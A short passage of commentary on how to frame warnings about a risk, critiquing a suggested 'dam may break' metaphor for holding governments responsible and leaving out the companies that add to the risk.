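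He suggests saying instead that a dam may break if governments do not strengthen existing policies. This is better because it identifies something governments can do and implies that the flood can still be prevented. But it holds governments responsible for prevention and still does not mention the companies that are adding to the risk.
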